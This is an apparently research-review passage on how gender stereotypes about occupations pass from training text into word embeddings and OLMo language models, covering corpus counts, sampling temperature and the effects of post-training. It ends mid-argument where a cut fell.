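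"Doctor", the textbook example, is a much weaker one. It lies closer to "man" in Google News but leans slightly female in Wikipedia, both in the text and in the vectors. Its best-known analogy, "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", depends on a rule that prevents the program from answering "doctor". A Turkish doctor can still become "he" in translation because the program has to choose between "he" and "she", and the raw ratio of male to female mentions matters for that choice. If the text as a whole mentions men more often than women, "doctor" can have a neutral vector and still get a male pronoun.

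The group comparisons by Caliskan and colleagues have held up better than results for any single word, though this doesn't guarantee that each effect size is right. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran WEAT on two recent embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, with 40 synthetic job postings. Twenty used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as independence and drive, and twenty used "communal" language, which stresses care and cooperation. The agentic postings lay closer to male terms, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. The attribute terms were several words each, so their wording may still affect these figures. The geometry of newer vectors may also affect them, because the vectors tend to crowd into a few directions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes evening out their spread before running the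 test. Whether a high score predicts worse treatment of anyone is a separate question, and *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) traces how researchers came to use WEAT as a predictor when its inventors had meant it only as an indicator.

The account of how associations form also applies to models newer than word2vec. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends Levy and Goldberg's kind of analysis to models that predict the next word, and finds that concepts emerge as the main directions of variation in the statistics of the training text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) finds that both word embeddings and transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, contain structures that follow from co-occurrence. Those structures remained even when the researchers substantially changed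 the co-occurrence counts, because many words collectively support them. If gender works the same way, deleting every sentence containing both "nurse" and "she" would leave much of the association in place.

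## Does text mirror the imbalance between men and women at work, or exaggerate it?

A corpus can rank jobs correctly by their share of women and still exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose women make up 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the workers in four occupations, but 5, 35, 65 and 95 per cent of the people a corpus describes in those occupations. The two sets of figures correlate perfectly, although the gaps between occupations are 50 per cent wider in the text. Most research on this question reports correlations, which show whether the jobs with more women in the workforce also have more women in the text. To find out whether text exaggerates the differences, researchers need to measure both on the same scale.

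### Job titles against official statistics

Caliskan and colleagues found that the gender associations of occupation words in web text very closely match the share of women in those occupations. They scored 50 occupation words in a GloVe embedding of that text by how much closer each lay to female terms than to male ones, in units of the standard deviation of its similarities to all those terms. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A similar test on first names that both men and women use gave a correlation of 0.84 with the 1990 census. The gender balance of a first name is a fact about the population, so the method evidently picks up facts as well as prejudices.

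The match was much weaker with British figures. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) compared 62 occupations with official UK employment statistics and found a correlation of 0.57, though it later gives 53 per cent. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. That share is 0.81 for the American comparison and 0.32 for the British one.

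The choice of words probably explains part of this. Sutton and colleagues kept only occupations with reliable statistics and one-word names, some of which have several meanings. "Secretary" ranked among the most male occupations, along with "manager" and "engineer". The embedding was trained on Wikipedia and news agency reports, where a secretary is often a government minister, so the word's vector may have little to do with office work. The text also wasn't especially British, since the news came from seven international sources. Mismatches like these lower a correlation even if writers describe every occupation accurately.

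### A century of embeddings and census data

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues extended the comparison back to 1910 in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018). They used nine existing embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, trained on American English texts and Google Books. For the present, they used the Google News embedding. They averaged the vectors of female words such as "she", did the same for male words, and measured which average each occupation was closer to. They took the share of women in each occupation from the US census.

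| Study | Text | Employment figures | Correlation | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliskan and colleagues | Web crawl | US, 2015 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Garg and colleagues | Google News | US, 2015 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Sutton and colleagues | Wikipedia and newswire | UK | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Garg and colleagues | Books and other texts, by decade | US, 1910–1990 | 0.35 or more | 0.12 or more |

In the Google News embeddings, occupations with about as many women as men had only a small gender lean, as one would expect if text mirrored the workforce. In the historical embeddings, however, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women lay closer to the male words in every decade. This male lean appears only in the published version of the paper. In the first version, posted under the same title, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) described balanced jobs as roughly neutral in those decades too.

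That lean is the most direct sign of exaggeration in the historical data, but word frequency could also explain it. Valentini and colleagues found that common words score as male even in Wikipedia text that has been shuffled to remove any associations. Some job titles are common words, and nobody has shown how much of the lean in the historical embeddings comes from frequency.

From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average gender score of occupations in the embeddings moved steadily towards neutral, while the average share of women in those occupations rose. Garg and colleagues' graph shows the two curves running close together, but Garg and colleagues had used a regression, a line fitted to the data, to convert the embedding scores to the workforce scale. The graph therefore shows that text and employment moved together, but it cannot show that the imbalance in the text was the same size as the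 imbalance in the workforce.

They also tested whether a given score corresponded to the same share of women in every decade. A single line fitted to the whole century had an r² of 0.236, and adjusting it separately for each decade raised that only to 0.298. According to the 2017 version, a score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce of about 12 per cent women whatever the decade. If writers had kept describing jobs as male long after women entered them, jobs with the same share of women would have had increasingly male scores over time. There is little sign of that, although a fit this loose could hide a moderate delay.

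Garg and colleagues also studied adjectives, which, unlike jobs, have no census data to compare against. They measured how strongly several hundred adjectives were associated with women or men in each decade, and found the largest change between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the American women's movement. Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", slowly became more associated with women after 1960, at a rate that would have made them neutral shortly after 2020. Words for appearance, such as "attractive" and "ugly", showed no significant change. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but outside the top hundred in 1990, while "emotional" became more strongly associated with women.

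The adjective results need more caution than the job results. The only outside check was a pair of surveys from 1977 and 1990 in which people rated adjectives as typical of men or women. The embeddings correlated with those ratings more than chance would predict, but r² was as low as about 0.10.

### Closer to stereotypes than to employment

If text only recorded who does which job, workforce shares should predict a job title's gender lean at least as well as people's opinions do. Garg and colleagues tested this using stereotype ratings that Bolukbasi's team had collected from crowd workers. In the published paper, the ratings accounted for 65.5 per cent of the variation in job titles' gender scores in the Google News embedding, and workforce shares accounted for 45.2 per cent. The 2017 version gave 66 and 41 per cent.

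The 2017 version also includes a regression with both predictors, which estimates how the embedding score changes with one while the other stays fixed. The ratings still predicted the score (p < 0.00001), but the workforce shares no longer did so detectably (p > 0.2). Among jobs that people rated equally feminine, knowing the actual share of women did not noticeably improve the prediction.

Employment may still influence text. People presumably think of nursing as female partly because most nurses are women, so employment can affect text through the stereotype, and a regression that holds the stereotype fixed excludes that effect. Employment and stereotype also overlap heavily, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate, and a p-value above 0.2 does not show that an effect is absent.

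The comparison also put the workforce figures at somewhat of a disadvantage. The crowd workers judged the same ambiguous single words that the embedding represents. The census counts people in official categories, which Garg and colleagues had to match to single words by hand, and its figures were for 2015, while the news articles spanned several years. When two predictors contain similar information, a joint regression tends to favour the one with less measurement error. The regression also can't show whether the stereotypes appeared first in people or in the news, because crowd workers read the news and journalists have the same stereotypes as other people.

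The published version instead compares residuals, the amounts by which individual jobs miss a fitted line. Garg and colleagues used the workforce share to predict each job's embedding score and, separately, its crowd rating, then recorded how far each job was from its predictions. The two sets of residuals had a correlation of 0.811, up from 0.65 in the first version. So if a job title leans further towards women in the news than its workforce would suggest, people usually also think of the job as more female than it is.

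This is good evidence that the embedding contains stereotypes that employment figures do not explain. Garg and colleagues go further and call the language of Google News "even more biased" than occupation data could account for. The residuals cannot show this if "more biased" means that the text widens the gender gaps between jobs. Residuals from a fitted line always average zero, so jobs that lean more female than predicted are balanced by jobs that lean more male, whether or not the text exaggerates overall.

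Crowd ratings may also match embedding scores more closely than employment data does because of which jobs are included. Over their full list of occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between crowd ratings and their own embedding scores, an r² of only 0.26. Garg and colleagues used a different measure and kept only occupations with census data.

### What changed in two centuries of books

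Jones, Amin and colleagues (2019), in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, looked at a longer period but had no employment figures to compare. They used other researchers' embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 2000, built from more than five million books in university libraries. They measured how much closer career, science, family and arts words lay to male words than to female ones, using lists of eight words each. The average size of the four gaps fell by almost two-thirds, from 0.054 to 0.019.

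All four gaps narrowed, though the evidence is weakest for science, where the trend did not pass a stricter test that corrects for making four comparisons. In 2000, career and science words were still closer to words for men, and family and arts words were still closer to words for women.

Jones and colleagues then measured the career and family links separately for women and men. Between 1800 and 2000, words for women in English books moved closer to career words, and words for men moved closer to family words. But the links between women and family and between men and careers did not weaken significantly. The stereotype faded because books added new associations to the old ones.

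Jones and colleagues point out that even a neutral observer would have linked women with science more often as more women became scientists, so the trend could reflect changing facts, changing attitudes or both. It could also reflect a change in whose books were published. The study doesn't add fully independent support to Garg and colleagues' findings, because both studies took their historical embeddings from the same project, which drew heavily on Google Books.

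*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (2023) applied WEAT to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75, using translated versions of the English word lists. Associations of men with careers, mathematics and science were stronger in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries, the opposite of what one might expect if stereotypes in text weakened steadily with economic development. However, translated word lists may work better in some languages than in others, and richer countries tend to have larger corpora, which give more precise vectors.

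### What writers mention and what they leave out

Reporting bias extends well beyond gender. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition* illustrated it with counts from about a trillion words of 2006-era web text.

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

Taken at face value, these counts would mean that people are murdered seven times as often as they blink, and are late fifteen times as often as they are punctual. The counts are skewed because people mention what is surprising or important and leave out what everyone already knows.

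Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies of English showing that writers tend to state a person's gender when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse" or "madam chairman", and to leave it out when readers will assume it. Linguists call this marking, and it explains why "male nurse" is more common than "female nurse". If "female doctor" is a common phrase, that may be because readers expect doctors to be men.

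Marking affects pronouns less than adjectives. A writer who sees no need to put "male" before "doctor" will still write "he" in the next sentence. So in the same newspaper, a count of gendered adjectives could overstate the unusual cases, while a count of pronouns could more closely match the people in the stories. An embedding combines both kinds of evidence, and none of the comparisons with employment separates them.

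A pronoun near the word "doctor" may refer to the patient instead. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, used a rule that counts "he went to the doctor" as a male doctor. Where patients and customers are as likely to be women as men, errors like this pull the counts towards equality and hide some of the imbalance among the workers.

The gender imbalance in text depends more on whom people write about than on the words they use. In the mid-2020s, only about a fifth of the biographies in the English Wikipedia were about women. Employment statistics count everyone now working in an occupation, while an encyclopedia covers its most prominent members, including some who died centuries ago, so even an encyclopedia that was accurate about every period would describe a more male medical profession than today's. Who does the writing also affects who gets written about.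 Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, cite studies suggesting that Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's users are disproportionately men.

On Wikipedia, "he" occurs more than three times as often as "she". Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, compared 36 words for men with 38 words for women in a web crawl of more than 630 billion words, and the male words were not significantly more frequent. This was a weak test, because the lists were short and the words in them had very different frequencies, so there could still be a large gap between "he" and "she" in the crawl. But the result suggests that men's share of mentions varies from one kind of text to another.

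### When "person" is closer to "man"

Occupations are a difficult case because the share of women differs from job to job. People in general are a simpler case, since about half of them are women. Bailey and colleagues tested whether words for people, such as "person", "someone" and "humanity", occur in the same kinds of context as words for men and words for women. Using an embedding of the web crawl, they calculated the average cosine similarity of 30 words for people to the lists of words for men and women.

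The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. According to the paper's supplement, the average similarity was 0.16 for men and 0.14 for women. The difference is small in absolute terms but consistent enough from word to word to give a medium effect size of 0.465. The effect size for science and arts words in Caliskan and colleagues' test was 1.24.

The pattern remained when Bailey and colleagues removed "he" and other words that people have traditionally used for a person of unknown gender, so that convention alone doesn't explain it. It also appeared with a different embedding program and in a corpus of biomedical research and clinical notes.

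They found a related asymmetry in personality traits. Words for women were closer to traits people consider typical of women, such as "compassionate", than to traits considered typical of men, such as "brave". Words for men were about equally close to both. So text seems to present women, but not men, as having a particular kind of personality. WEAT could not have detected this, because it subtracts the female similarities from the male ones before comparing the traits.

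The objection about word frequency is harder to dismiss. Bailey and colleagues considered whether the male words had better vectors because they were more common, but argued that extra noise in the female vectors would explain the result only if the noise skewed in one direction. Valentini and colleagues showed with shuffled text that frequency can cause such a skew, and "people" and "they" are very common words. The two gender lists have similar word frequencies, which makes this explanation less likely, but a test on shuffled text would be more convincing.

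If words for people generally lean male, that would help explain why gender-balanced occupations leaned male throughout the twentieth century in Garg and colleagues' data. "Lawyer" and "teacher" are words for people, so they might lean male for reasons unrelated to law or teaching. The near-neutral result for balanced jobs in Google News does not fit this explanation, unless the lean is weaker in recent journalism.

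### Counting faces instead of measuring vectors

Researchers can count the men and women in images and compare the result directly with employment figures, which avoids the problem of scale. For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor", "neighbour" and "banker". Three people classified the gender of each face. The researchers also scored the categories in the Google News embedding and put all the measures on a scale from −1 for entirely female to 1 for entirely male.

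Across 685 occupations with matching American labour statistics, the average gender score, on a scale from -1 (female) to 1 (male), was 0.08 in the real workforce and 0.15 in Google Images. The average occupation was therefore 54 per cent male in reality and 57.5 per cent male in the images, which exaggerated men's share by 3.5 percentage points. The average for news text was 0, which would mean that text understates men's presence at work.

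The result for text is much less secure than the result for images. Guilbeault and colleagues rescaled the embedding scores, which are not percentages, so that the most female category was at −1 and the most male at 1. Zero is therefore the midpoint between the two most extreme categories, and it need not correspond to a job with equal numbers of men and women. They report similar results with other scalings, but no scaling can make a cosine similarity measure how many men and women do a job.

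A difference between text and images makes sense because a sentence like "The doctor administered the test" doesn't indicate the doctor's gender, whereas a photograph of the doctor almost always suggests one. The gender associations of individual categories in text and images were only moderately correlated, at 0.5. In an experiment with 423 Americans, those who searched Google for pictures of occupations had stronger gender associations afterward than those who searched for written descriptions.

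Portrayals of men and women can also misrepresent their ages. In a 2025 study, Guilbeault and colleagues found that women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, although US census figures since 2009 show no clear age difference between women and men in the workforce. Women working in sales were older than their male counterparts in every census year the researchers examined, but looked younger in Google Images.

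Some of the image collections recorded celebrities' real ages, so the age gap cannot be due only to make-up or viewers' guesses. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in the IMDb pictures and about 3.3 years younger in the Wikipedia ones. But film and television may really employ younger women. If so, the celebrity pictures reflect that industry accurately but give a false impression of working women in general.

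For text, Guilbeault and colleagues used nine language models, mainly GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. They measured how strongly the model linked each of the 3,495 categories with men rather than women and with old age rather than youth. The two scores had a correlation of 0.87, so categories linked more with men also tended to be linked more with old age. "Chairman of the board" was at the older, male end and "intern" was near the younger, female end. In the census, however, an occupation's share of women has had no correlation with its median age over the past decade.

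The mismatch is striking, but the two comparisons cover slightly different things. The categories include general roles such as "novice", which imply an age by definition and do not appear in the census. A correlation across categories also does not show that the text describes individual women as younger than individual men. The same researchers tested that more directly with résumés written by ChatGPT. Because that experiment concerns decisions, a later section covers it.

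### Agreement on the order, doubt about the size

Text and employment figures rank occupations from most male to most female in roughly the same order, and the two moved together as women entered more jobs in the later twentieth century. Where they differ, text tends to match popular belief about the job. This is a kind of distortion, but it doesn't show that text exaggerates the overall divide between male and female occupations. The clearest evidence of exaggeration concerns images and ages, where researchers could compare the portrayal with a head count or an age in years.

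Embeddings are a poor tool for judging whether text exaggerates the imbalance between men and women at work. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the gender association of stereotyped words was nearly twice as strong in the vectors as in the text they came from. A wide gap between "nurse" and "engineer" in an embedding might therefore come from the software, even if writers described both jobs accurately. A better test would compare the share of women among the people a corpus describes as nurses or engineers with the share of women in those jobs in the same country and period. The count of women in Dolma, an open corpus for training language models, is a step towards measuring the text itself.

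## What happens to the stereotype between the training text and the finished chatbot?

Most companies keep their chatbots' training text private, so outsiders can study only what the models write. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models and their training text, along with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Researchers can therefore count how many women are described as doctors or mechanics in the training text, in the base model's output, and in the output of each later version.

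### Women in the Dolma corpus

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, made these counts for the first OLMo 7B and its corpus, Dolma, which contains about three trillion word-pieces. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents and counted gendered words such as "she", "his" and "uncle" in the sentences that named the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 84.8 per cent. The share was about 18 per cent for computing jobs and 13 per cent for construction jobs.

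Percentages like these are on the same scale as workforce shares, unlike the cosine scores of an embedding. For most of the occupations, women's share in Dolma was lower than in US labour statistics, so this corpus appears to understate women's presence at work. But some of the gendered words counted refer to patients or customers rather than workers, so men's share among the doctors themselves, for example, may be higher than the count shows.

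### How picking the likeliest word widens a gap

A model can learn the proportions in its corpus exactly and still exaggerate them when it writes. Suppose 60 per cent of the doctors in a corpus are "he" and 40 per cent are "she", and the model gives the two pronouns the same probabilities. The software that runs the model must then pick one. If it always picks the likelier pronoun, every doctor is "he". If it samples, meaning it draws at random according to the probabilities, about 60 per cent are. Always picking the likelier pronoun therefore produces amplification, a larger gender gap in the model's output than in the text it learned from.

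Many systems compromise between the two methods by adjusting the probabilities before sampling. They raise each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a setting called temperature, and rescale the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures make the likelier words even more likely.

| How the software chooses | "He" if the model's probability is 60% | "He" if the model's probability is 80% |
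|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1.0 | 60% | 80% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 64% | 88% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 69% | 94% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.2 | 88% | 99.9% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | 100% |

Other settings remove unlikely words altogether. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches 90 per cent, and drops the rest. Both pronouns would remain possible in the doctor example, but if "he" alone had 92 per cent, "she" would never appear. Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Unsaid*, warn that a word's absence from a model's output doesn't mean that the model gives it no probability. The first pronoun chosen can also decide a character's gender for the whole story, since later pronouns have to agree with it.

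This kind of narrowing favours whichever gender is already more common in a job. It would turn a job that is 60 per cent "she" into one done only by women. This widens the differences between jobs but doesn't make every job more male.

### The first OLMo base model wrote about fewer women than its corpus

Thaler and colleagues gave the base model 23 unfinished sentences about each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and collected 50 continuations of each sentence under four sampling settings. They counted a continuation only if all its gendered words were of one gender.

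Women's share was an average of 8.5 percentage points lower than in Dolma. It was lower in 21 of 22 sectors, by as much as 15.7 points in farming, fishing and forestry, and higher only in cleaning, by 2.7 points.

Narrowing to the most likely words doesn't explain this fall well. One of the four settings was plain sampling at a temperature of 1, and the choice of setting made little difference. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the jobs differ so much from one another that the statistic Thaler and colleagues used could miss a modest effect of the settings. But women were also the majority in Dolma for personal care jobs such as hairdresser and nanny, so narrowing should have raised their share of those jobs, and it fell by 5.6 points.

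Some of the fall may come from the way the researchers counted. For example, a corpus might make 70 per cent of its doctors men and mention a patient, equally likely to be a man or a woman, in every sentence about a doctor. Counting all the gendered words would then give 60 per cent male. A model that reproduced this corpus perfectly would still make 70 per cent of its doctors men, and the filter for texts with a single gender would recover that figure. Women's share would therefore appear to fall by ten points between corpus and model, although nothing had changed. The same error would raise women's share in jobs where they are the majority, though, so it can't explain the result for personal care.

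### The association forms early in pre-training

Researchers can use later OLMo models to see when the association appears. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined over 780 checkpoints from several model families. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they fit a stereotype, and recorded how often a model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, with about a billion adjustable numbers, this score rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pre-training, while the model was also learning basic language skills.

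Yahia and colleagues also calculated pointwise mutual information, the measure of co-occurrence that word2vec approximates, from samples of the training text. The models tended to prefer a stereotyped sentence more strongly when its words occurred together more often. This correlation was absent before training, was consistently significant from step 2,000 of well over a million, and remained largely stable through post-training. However, the scores cover several kinds of stereotype, not just gender.

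In another experiment, they tested whether post-training replaces the association or leaves it in place. They added random noise to a model's internal representation of the person or group in a sentence, which weakened its preference for the stereotype, and then restored one part of the original internal state. In gender sentences, states copied from a base model restored the preference in the post-trained version about as well as that version's own states did. States copied from the post-trained version also restored the preference in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to leave the learned association largely intact, at least in the three small models they tested this way.

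But a model can write about more women and still keep its stereotypes. The sentence pairs measure which gender a model associates with a trait or role, not how often it makes a character a woman when the gender isn't specified.

### Post-training raised women's share

Developers usually post-train a model in several steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. Preference training then takes pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. OLMo does this with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Some developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems that a program can verify.

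Thaler and colleagues tested two post-trained versions of OLMo 7B. OLMo 7B SFT had only supervised fine-tuning, while OLMo 7B Instruct also had preference training. The table shows how many percentage points women's share in each model's output was above or below their share in Dolma.

| Sector | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, physical and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
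| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Office and administrative support | −3.0 | +16.3 | +37.5 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Average | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

Not all of the rise between the first two columns is due to training. The base model had to complete a sentence, while the post-trained models received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]." Asking for a specific person may bring out more women. But the two post-trained models received the same requests, so the further rise of almost 17 points between them is better evidence for the effect of preference training.

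Women's share of the people in architecture and engineering rose from about 19 per cent in Dolma to about 70 per cent in the final model's output. In construction it rose from about 13 per cent to roughly a quarter. The trades most associated with men thus stayed at the male end of the ranking, and Thaler and colleagues conclude that the stereotype of "men's jobs" persisted to some extent. The rest of the ranking changed more. In Dolma, women's share was much lower among scientists than among office workers, but in the final model the two shares were level. Across all jobs, the correlation with Dolma fell to moderate or low.

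Thaler and colleagues looked for the cause in the post-training data. In the example answers for fine-tuning, 39 per cent of gendered associations with jobs were female, a more balanced mix than in Dolma. This may have helped, but the model did not simply copy the new proportions. For installation and repair jobs, the female share was 52 per cent in the fine-tuning data, but in the fine-tuned model's output it was even lower than in Dolma.

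In the preference data, men outnumbered women in both the accepted and the rejected answers, but the average imbalance was smaller in the accepted answers (12.8 per cent) than in the rejected ones (20.4 per cent). Preference training works on the difference between the two, so it can push a model towards writing about women even when the accepted answers still mention more men. Thaler and colleagues did not test this by retraining the model with balanced pairs.

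### OLMo 3, one stage at a time

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compared four checkpoints of a newer model, OLMo 3 7B: the base model and the versions after fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint generated short narratives about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. The prompt stated the person's gender for half of the 19,200 narratives, and for the other half it told the model to "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)". A smaller language model then classified the character's gender as male, female or unstated.

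A model's default gender is the gender it gives a person when the prompt states none. Gadhia and colleagues use odds ratios to report how this default changes during training. The odds of a female character are the number of female characters divided by the number of male ones, so they are 1 if half the characters are women and 4 (80/20) if 80 per cent are. An odds ratio divides the odds for one model by the odds for another. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning.

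How much an odds ratio of 3.14 changes women's share depends on the starting share, so it doesn't mean that the model's text included roughly three times as many women. These calculated examples show how the effect varies.

| Women's share in the base model | After fine-tuning (2.31) | After preference training (2.77) | After reinforcement learning (3.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
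| 10% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

A job that starts at 50 per cent female gains 26 points over the three stages, while one that starts at 1 per cent gains only two. Post-training can therefore raise the odds of a woman by the same factor in every occupation and still leave nearly all carpenters male.

Differences between occupations were much larger than differences between stages. The odds that a character was female, as a multiple of the odds for artists, were 0.006 for carpenters, 0.016 for mechanics, 0.23 for engineers, 7.40 for nurses and 8.21 for secretaries. If 80 per cent of the artists were women, these ratios would mean that about 2 per cent of carpenters, 48 per cent of engineers and 97 per cent of nurses were women. Doctors, at 1.10, did not differ detectably from artists.

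Most of the shift came with fine-tuning. Gadhia and colleagues describe a steady increase from stage to stage, but the evidence for the later steps is weaker. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the odds ratios (the ranges of values compatible with the data) overlap a good deal, running from 1.72 to 3.11 for fine-tuning and from 2.14 to 4.62 for reinforcement learning. The regression also estimates one effect per stage for all occupations together, so the odds ratios cannot show whether the shift was larger for some jobs than for others.

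Higher temperatures also lowered the odds of a female character, as expected from narrowing in a model that already leans female. Gadhia and colleagues' estimate implies that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, the full range they used, multiplied those odds by about 2.6, nearly as much as all of post-training did. Whoever sets the temperature can therefore change the share of women without retraining the model. A university education also doubled the odds of a female character.

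Gadhia and colleagues also measured how much the content of the narratives varied within each set when the prompt stated the gender. The base model's narratives about women were slightly more varied than those about men. Every stage of post-training made the narratives about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, but the increase for women was only 0.27 after fine-tuning and was not significant after the later stages. The finished model thus wrote about more women when it chose the gender, but when the prompt asked for a woman, its narratives were less varied than those about men.

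### What might explain the shift in OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the surplus of female words in the fine-tuning data is too small to account for the shift. They counted the gendered words in its roughly 2.1 million examples and found 7.7 per cent more female words than male ones, which means 52 per cent were female.

The OLMo 3 base model already wrote about women in most of the occupations tested, so data this close to balance should hardly have pushed it further towards women. Such data could still have a large effect on a model that mostly wrote about men, by pulling it towards equality. Mentions of specific occupations in the data were also mostly male, but this finding is less informative than it seems, because the classifier covered the users' requests and not the answers that fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate.

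Totals for the whole dataset may also hide the examples that matter, because most of the data consists of mathematics, code and other tasks with no fictional workers. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traced the recurring names and settings of chatbot fiction, such as a lighthouse keeper called Elias, to a small part of OLMo 3's post-training data. Stories with these unusual words made up only 3.8 per cent of the stories in that data but strongly influenced what the model wrote. If a few thousand stories about women had a similar influence, they would barely change a count of "she" across millions of examples.

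The word count also left out some of the training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they started this version from one they had already fine-tuned on a different dataset to reason step by step, rather than directly from the base model. The jump that Gadhia and colleagues attribute to one round of fine-tuning therefore spans two rounds, and they examined the data for only the second.

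Other language models wrote much of the material used to turn OLMo 3 into a chatbot. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. For many of the preference pairs, they used Alibaba's large Qwen3 32B model to write the better answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B to write the worse one. If GPT-4.1 tends to make its characters women, or if the large Qwen model does so more than the small one, OLMo 3 could have learned to do the same. Counting the female characters in those answers would test this.

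Post-training might also have narrowed the model's choices to a few recurring characters. Chatbots reuse names heavily. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that 16.6 per cent of characters in LLM-written French stories were called Leo, compared with 0.7 per cent of babies in the French birth registry. When a few names dominate, their genders largely determine the gender balance. In OLMo 3, however, post-training made the narratives more varied and each word slightly less predictable on average. This counts against a general narrowing, though an average over hundreds of words could hide a narrower choice of names.

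### Why the two base models disagree

In both studies, post-training raised women's share, but the base models started on opposite sides of the US workforce figures. The older base model underrepresented women relative to both the workforce and its corpus. The OLMo 3 base model gave women a higher share than US labour statistics do for nearly all of the 84 occupations from which Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15. They use the workforce figures as a reference point, not a target.

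The difference in how the studies identify gender is unlikely to explain a reversal. Thaler and colleagues relied on lists of words, so they discarded any text about a female doctor that mentioned her father. This could have skewed their results if texts about women mention men more often than texts about men mention women. Gadhia and colleagues' classifier could use names and the rest of the text. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) likewise used names rather than pronouns, because a story may contain several characters or be in the first person. When Gadhia and colleagues checked their classifier on narratives with a stated gender, it chose the wrong gender in 5.5 per cent of cases. Errors at that rate would turn a true share of 30 per cent women into about 32 per cent. The check combined all four checkpoints, though, so the rate for the base model could be higher.

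The training text changed more. OLMo 7B learned from 2.5 trillion word-pieces of Dolma, and OLMo 3 from up to 5.9 trillion of a new version. Before post-training, Ettinger and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on another 100 billion word-pieces in a stage called midtraining. They label more than half of that material synthetic, and about 6 per cent consists of instructions with answers. The OLMo 3 base model had therefore already learned from some of the kind of text that developers use to make a chatbot, and it could have picked up any preference for female characters in that text before post-training. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotype scores in OLMo 2 stayed stable through midtraining, but they did not measure default gender.

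The prompts may matter most. The older base model continued short openings such as "The [occupation] is". The newer one was given the same words at the end of a long paragraph that introduced a personal narrative about someone's background, aspirations and challenges, and listed gender and ethnicity among the details to fill in. In a base model's training text, such an introduction probably leads into writing exercises and character profiles more often than news reports or biographies. The exercises and profiles could easily contain more women. Running both sets of prompts on both base models would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the training text.

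## Do current models still take the good doctor to be a man?

In English stories, several recent models portray workers as women more often than as men, though models still tend to choose men in some other languages. The evidence on whether models associate being good at a job with men is more limited and shows no consistent preference for men.

Whether a model treats doctors as male by default is a separate question from whether it rates male doctors as more competent. The default can arise because the training text mentions more male doctors than female ones. But the number of men in a profession doesn't show how skilled they are, so a model would have to learn to rate them as more competent from something else, such as writers who praise male doctors more than female ones.

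An equation shows how the default and the judgment combine:

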